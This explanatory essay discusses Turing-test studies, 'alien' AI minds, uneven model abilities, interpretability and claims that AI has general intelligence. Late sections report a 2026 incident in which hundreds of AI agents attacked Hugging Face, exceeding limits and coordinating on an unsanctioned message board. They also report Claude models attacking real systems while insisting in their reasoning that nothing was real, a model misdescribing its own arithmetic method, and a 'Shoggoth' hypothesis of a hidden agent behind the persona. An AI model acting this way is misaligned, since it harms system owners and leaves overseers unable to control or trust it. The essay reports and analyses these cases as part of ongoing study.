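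Interrogators tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12% of games. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The critic in Turing's paper would have said that it already did so in 1950.

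### Disputes over whether a machine has passed

Jones and Bergen acknowledge that in earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Part of the disagreement since then is about what counts as passing. Jones and Bergen use 50%, the rate expected if interrogators cannot tell machine from human. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met that standard even without the persona, since interrogators correctly identified them 64% and 62% of the time. But on Copeland's reading, the pass mark is the man's success rate in the man-and-woman game, which nobody in this experiment played. Jones and Bergen accept that the interrogator's task would probably be harder if both witnesses pretended to be women.

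Hayes and Ford raised a more general problem in 1995. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, and a cleverer judge might have found one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could recognise ELIZA, so they were not just guessing, and they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human significantly more often than chance. That is much better evidence than a tie. It does not show how experts would do, or what would happen in a conversation of several hours, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying both.

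Critics can also say that the people who wrote the persona deserve some of the credit. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would fail by saying it was an AI. They still think it significant that the models did worse when they had to work out for themselves how to seem human.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tried to remove this difficulty by having the model write its own persona. They ran their test in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 participants. They expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but only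 two of the 23 question-by-question verdicts that relied on it were correct.

The study is small, and its 95% margin of error is compatible with judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong. It did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that the judges could spot one, and the researchers told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length.

Segersven and Henttonen also report an earlier test among rock climbers whose result was closer to what French expected. The language model could produce the facts and slang of climbing, but it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the Finnish games, by contrast, questions about the physical world and bodily experience gave judges no advantage, though judges used that approach only 14 times.

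In the persona that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test, the imitator is a student or working adult between 18 and 35. The aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be believable as an ordinary person. The imitator may forget details and give evasive answers, and should not understand things too quickly.

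## What "very different" means in debates about alien machine minds

ChatGPT's persona in the Finnish test hid whatever was unusual about the model behind it. People who think such models are very unusual often call them "alien", but they don't all mean the same thing. A machine could differ from people in its abilities, inner workings or goals, and it could differ in one without differing in the others. The chess computers of the 1990s could only play chess, and they chose moves by searching far more positions than any human player could, but few people supposed that they wanted anything.

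Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They find that some writers use "alien" for an unfamiliar range of abilities and others for goals that diverge from human intentions. The word can also describe scientific ideas that existing researchers were unlikely to come up with. People can understand such an idea once someone has written it down, so it need not come from an alien way of thinking. Pierucci and colleagues add another sense, in which a model is alien if it makes internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept.

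Turing's question about very different thinking covers a machine's inner workings and, less directly, the abilities that result from them. It doesn't mention goals. Several recent writers on alien minds, including Pierucci and colleagues, discuss this subject without citing Turing.

### A Millennium problem and ordinary office work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Pierucci and colleagues report that about ten thousand AI agents produced the solution, exchanging millions of messages. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. When Pierucci and colleagues wrote, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which evaluates solutions, had called the problem "apparently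 settled" but had not finished its formal review.

Two months later Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

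Epoch ran an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in that round scored 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under a month.

Most people would also fall short of Epoch's standard, and a fine mathematician may be a poor graphic designer, so falling short is not in itself alien. It is stranger when combined with the ability to settle a Millennium problem, since we would expect someone who could do that to know which findings in a short article matter. But the comparison is loose, because OpenAI had thousands of agents working together and Epoch was testing single models.

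In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests that the pattern arises partly because current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. A computer can check a proof, but Epoch had to grade its tasks by hand. Some of the unevenness may therefore come from how companies train models, and better ways of grading could reduce it. Pachocki, who doesn't mention Turing, thinks the difference goes deeper. He calls machine intelligence "not directly comparable to human intelligence" and says it comes from a fundamentally different process.

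In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use "strange intelligence" to mean a mixture of superhuman abilities and surprising failures. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They reject ranking all intelligent things on one scale because there are so many kinds of goal and environment, and no correct way to weigh them.

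Suppose a machine scores 10 for proofs and 4 for editing, and a person scores 5 and 8. The machine has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, if the two tasks count equally, but the person leads 7 to 6 if editing counts double. The ranking depends on the weights, and nothing about the machine or the person determines which weights to use.

On this view, a bizarre failure at one task doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has it, either. This is a useful warning about single examples, but failures across many kinds of work are still evidence about how general a model's intelligence is, even without an overall score.

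The failures also change quickly. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes a test that added irrelevant details to mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems. In November 2026, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the newest models was no longer about simple errors, which made it harder to describe. Hayes and Ford's forecast of a machine brilliant at some things and inept at others has held up better than most examples of what machines do badly.

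### Adding 36 and 59

Uneven abilities are only indirect evidence of a different way of thinking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as ours does, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They describe the Turing test as a test of outward familiarity in speech, though they don't cite Turing's paper.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives an example of inward difference in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 and found two routes running in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a stored association between numbers ending in 6 and 9 and a total ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct total.

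When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That did not match the activity they had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. An interrogator who suspects that a witness thinks strangely might ask it how it thinks, and this model would have described the method a person uses.

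A mistake might not reveal the machine either. In Turing's sample sum, the witness seems to have forgotten to carry a 1. Someone who does that when adding 36 and 59 gets 85. A machine whose rough estimate came out at 86 instead of 92 would also get 85, but for quite a different reason.

The study is good evidence that the model did not add the way children learn to, and that its explanation was not a report of what it had done. It is much weaker evidence on whether the model thinks. A pocket calculator also adds by an unfamiliar method, and few people call that thinking. The model's method isn't entirely foreign, since someone doing mental arithmetic might well estimate the total and check the last digit. People also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning.

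Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, may be a stronger case of inward difference. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the program mislabels it. Critics have taken this to show that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the 2019 explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments found that the programs responded consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see. If they are right, the programs are making reasonable use of information that we lack.

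### Distinctions without a human concept

In these cases people could eventually describe what the machine was doing. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model might also use internal distinctions that nobody could put into human terms, which they call xeno-representations.

In one thought experiment, a model's internal state is shifted gradually from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what a mathematical system can prove about itself. If A and B are the two states, the points between them are (1 − α)A + αB, with α running from 0 to 1. A halfway point always exists arithmetically, but it would be interesting only if the model used it, for instance if moving the state there changed the model's output in a consistent way that no familiar concept described.

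Part of their case is mathematical. Any set of internal states defines a possible distinction between the states in the set and those outside it, so N states allow 2^N distinctions. Ten on/off units have 1,024 states and therefore 2^1024 possible distinctions, a number with 309 digits. If there are infinitely many states, the distinctions are uncountable by Cantor's theorem, so no list could include them all. All finite descriptions can go on one list, so some distinctions must have no finite description.

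Pierucci and colleagues accept that this shows only how many distinctions are possible, and that a model may use very few of them. The same argument would also apply to a human brain or a row of light switches.

Their argument about research methods is better. People who study a model's internal activity usually begin with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for something that corresponds to it, so they will mostly find human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues would instead look for a pattern that recurs in many contexts, alter it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes reliably. Only then would they ask what the pattern means. If every interpretation remained weak or unstable, the pattern would be a candidate xeno-representation.

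Researchers have so far not confirmed that any language model uses a concept people have no word for, and the examples they describe are hypothetical. They expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mainly from human writing. Even a confirmed example would not be enough to show that a model thinks in an alien way, because the human brain probably also relies on patterns that nobody has words for, such as when someone recognises a face. Researchers would have to compare the model's patterns with the brain's as well as with our vocabulary.

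### Indifference, and what may lie behind the persona

"Alien" has a more threatening sense when applied to goals. Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of design and technology, warned in *The New York Times* in 2015 that an AI that found humans irrelevant might be worse than one that wanted to kill them. Such indifference doesn't require an unfamiliar way of thinking, since a human developer can drain a marsh without any ill will toward the frogs that live there.

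For language models, the dispute is partly about whose goals to look for. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Persona Selection Model, an account by Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic. It holds that a model first learns, by predicting text, to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose goals researchers can then study in roughly human terms.

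The Shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is at the other extreme. It holds that the underlying model is itself an agent and only plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that such an agent's goals could be "alien or inscrutable". They present the view as a hypothesis for testing whether there is any agent beyond the persona.

Both sides have to explain the AI security incidents of 2026. In one, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that the agents ignored other limits but still refrained from social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access. This could be an agent with odd priorities, but it could equally be a humanlike character whose training had covered one rule better than others. He also argues that enough training on very hard tasks can teach a model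 with apparently good values to bend them to reach its goal, which people also do.

Anthropic investigated other incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Pierucci and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that nothing was real, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude "believed" from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say the case is neither evidence of a xeno-representation nor clear evidence of a hidden agent.

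The Shoggoth view would gain support if researchers found a goal that persisted across very different personas and explained behaviour that none of the personas explained. Even that would not answer Turing's question about how machines think, because a machine could think in very unfamiliar ways while pursuing an ordinary goal, such as finishing its task, or think much as people do while wanting something no person has ever wanted.

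### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson's account of the commentary for the University of California describes the three levels of evidence they use. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. The four writers think the best models reach the second level, and they point out that few humans reach the third.

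Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues regard the human brain as only one possible design for an intelligent system. In reply to critics who think general intelligence needs a body, they say people would call a bodiless alien intelligent if it communicated by radio (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly rejects tying intelligence in general to any particular kind of body, though it accepts that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body.

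Chen and colleagues do connect their case with Turing, writing in a passage quoted by Daily Nous that he "suggested that humans might not embody the only way to be intelligent". This is a close paraphrase of the question in Turing's 1950 paper, but it turns a question he attributed to a critic into his own suggestion. In the comments on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran adds that Turing's paper is about thinking and hardly uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

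Another commenter, Daniel Story, thinks the definition of general intelligence shifts. Chen and colleagues first define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this human-centred bias, although their own definition is human-centred. If they gave up that definition, they would need another reason to treat olympiads and doctoral problems as the main evidence. Turing's critic was worried about machines that do badly at a human task because they think differently, and good results on human tasks can't help anyone recognise such a machine.

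Chen and colleagues compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to give accurate answers. Will Conner finds this comparison much too brief and objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations. His objection has become less damaging to their conclusion since February. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used an unsanctioned message board to divide up work, and some risked their own tasks to gather information for the group.

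The philosopher Tim Maudlin returns to the lookup-table machine to argue that good answers alone don't establish intelligence. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar to what we do". He compares this to judging at a glance that the fruit in a shop grew on a plant. A glance is not enough once we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin would be more willing to credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

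A machine that thinks very differently might never meet Maudlin's standard, depending on how much similarity is "appropriate". His alien example shows that he doesn't insist on human biology, and he treats evolution as evidence, which leaves room for other kinds. In a discussion of the same commentary on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a commenter who is less optimistic about human-level AI than Chen and colleagues suggests that researchers could look for such evidence by altering a model's internal states and checking whether the results support the claim that it uses a particular algorithm or has a systematic model of the world. Work of this kind, which includes the addition study, could show whether a model's method resembles ours, but Maudlin would still have to say how close a resemblance he wants.

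### A mind or a library

Melanie Mitchell doubts that "mind" is the right word for language models. In 2025 she reviewed Christopher Summerfield's *These Strange New Minds* for the TLS, a literary weekly. Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks language models have minds of a sort. People learn from both language and perception, but a model trained only as a chatbot learns from language alone, so Summerfield concludes that any thinking it does "will inevitably be very different from our own". This is almost Turing's wording, and the idea is similar, but Mitchell's review doesn't mention him.

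Mitchell contrasts this with the view that a language model is a "cultural technology", a way of organising information that is more like a library than a person. Nobody would say that the Library of Congress knows more than any living human. She observes that language models arguably have no sense of self, motivations, feelings or memory of their own experiences. She does not claim that no machine could ever have a mind, and she complains that Summerfield conflates that question with whether today's models have one. If she is right about today's models, they are not an example of the different kind of thinking that Turing's critic had in mind.

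Summerfield relies on what he calls the duck test. If something swims and quacks like a duck, we should assume it probably is one. Mitchell replies that people readily see a mind in anything that talks fluently, as many users of ELIZA did. The duck test is also an awkward way to argue for a strange mind, because it counts resemblance to us as evidence.

Mitchell thinks the choice of words has practical effects. A mind that reads a book and thinks about it does not infringe copyright, but a library that hosts illegal copies does. Her library comparison suits the chatbots of early 2025 better than the agents of 2026. Pierucci and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which a library does not do. It is harder to deny that such agents have motivations, but their messages don't show that they have feelings or a sense of self.
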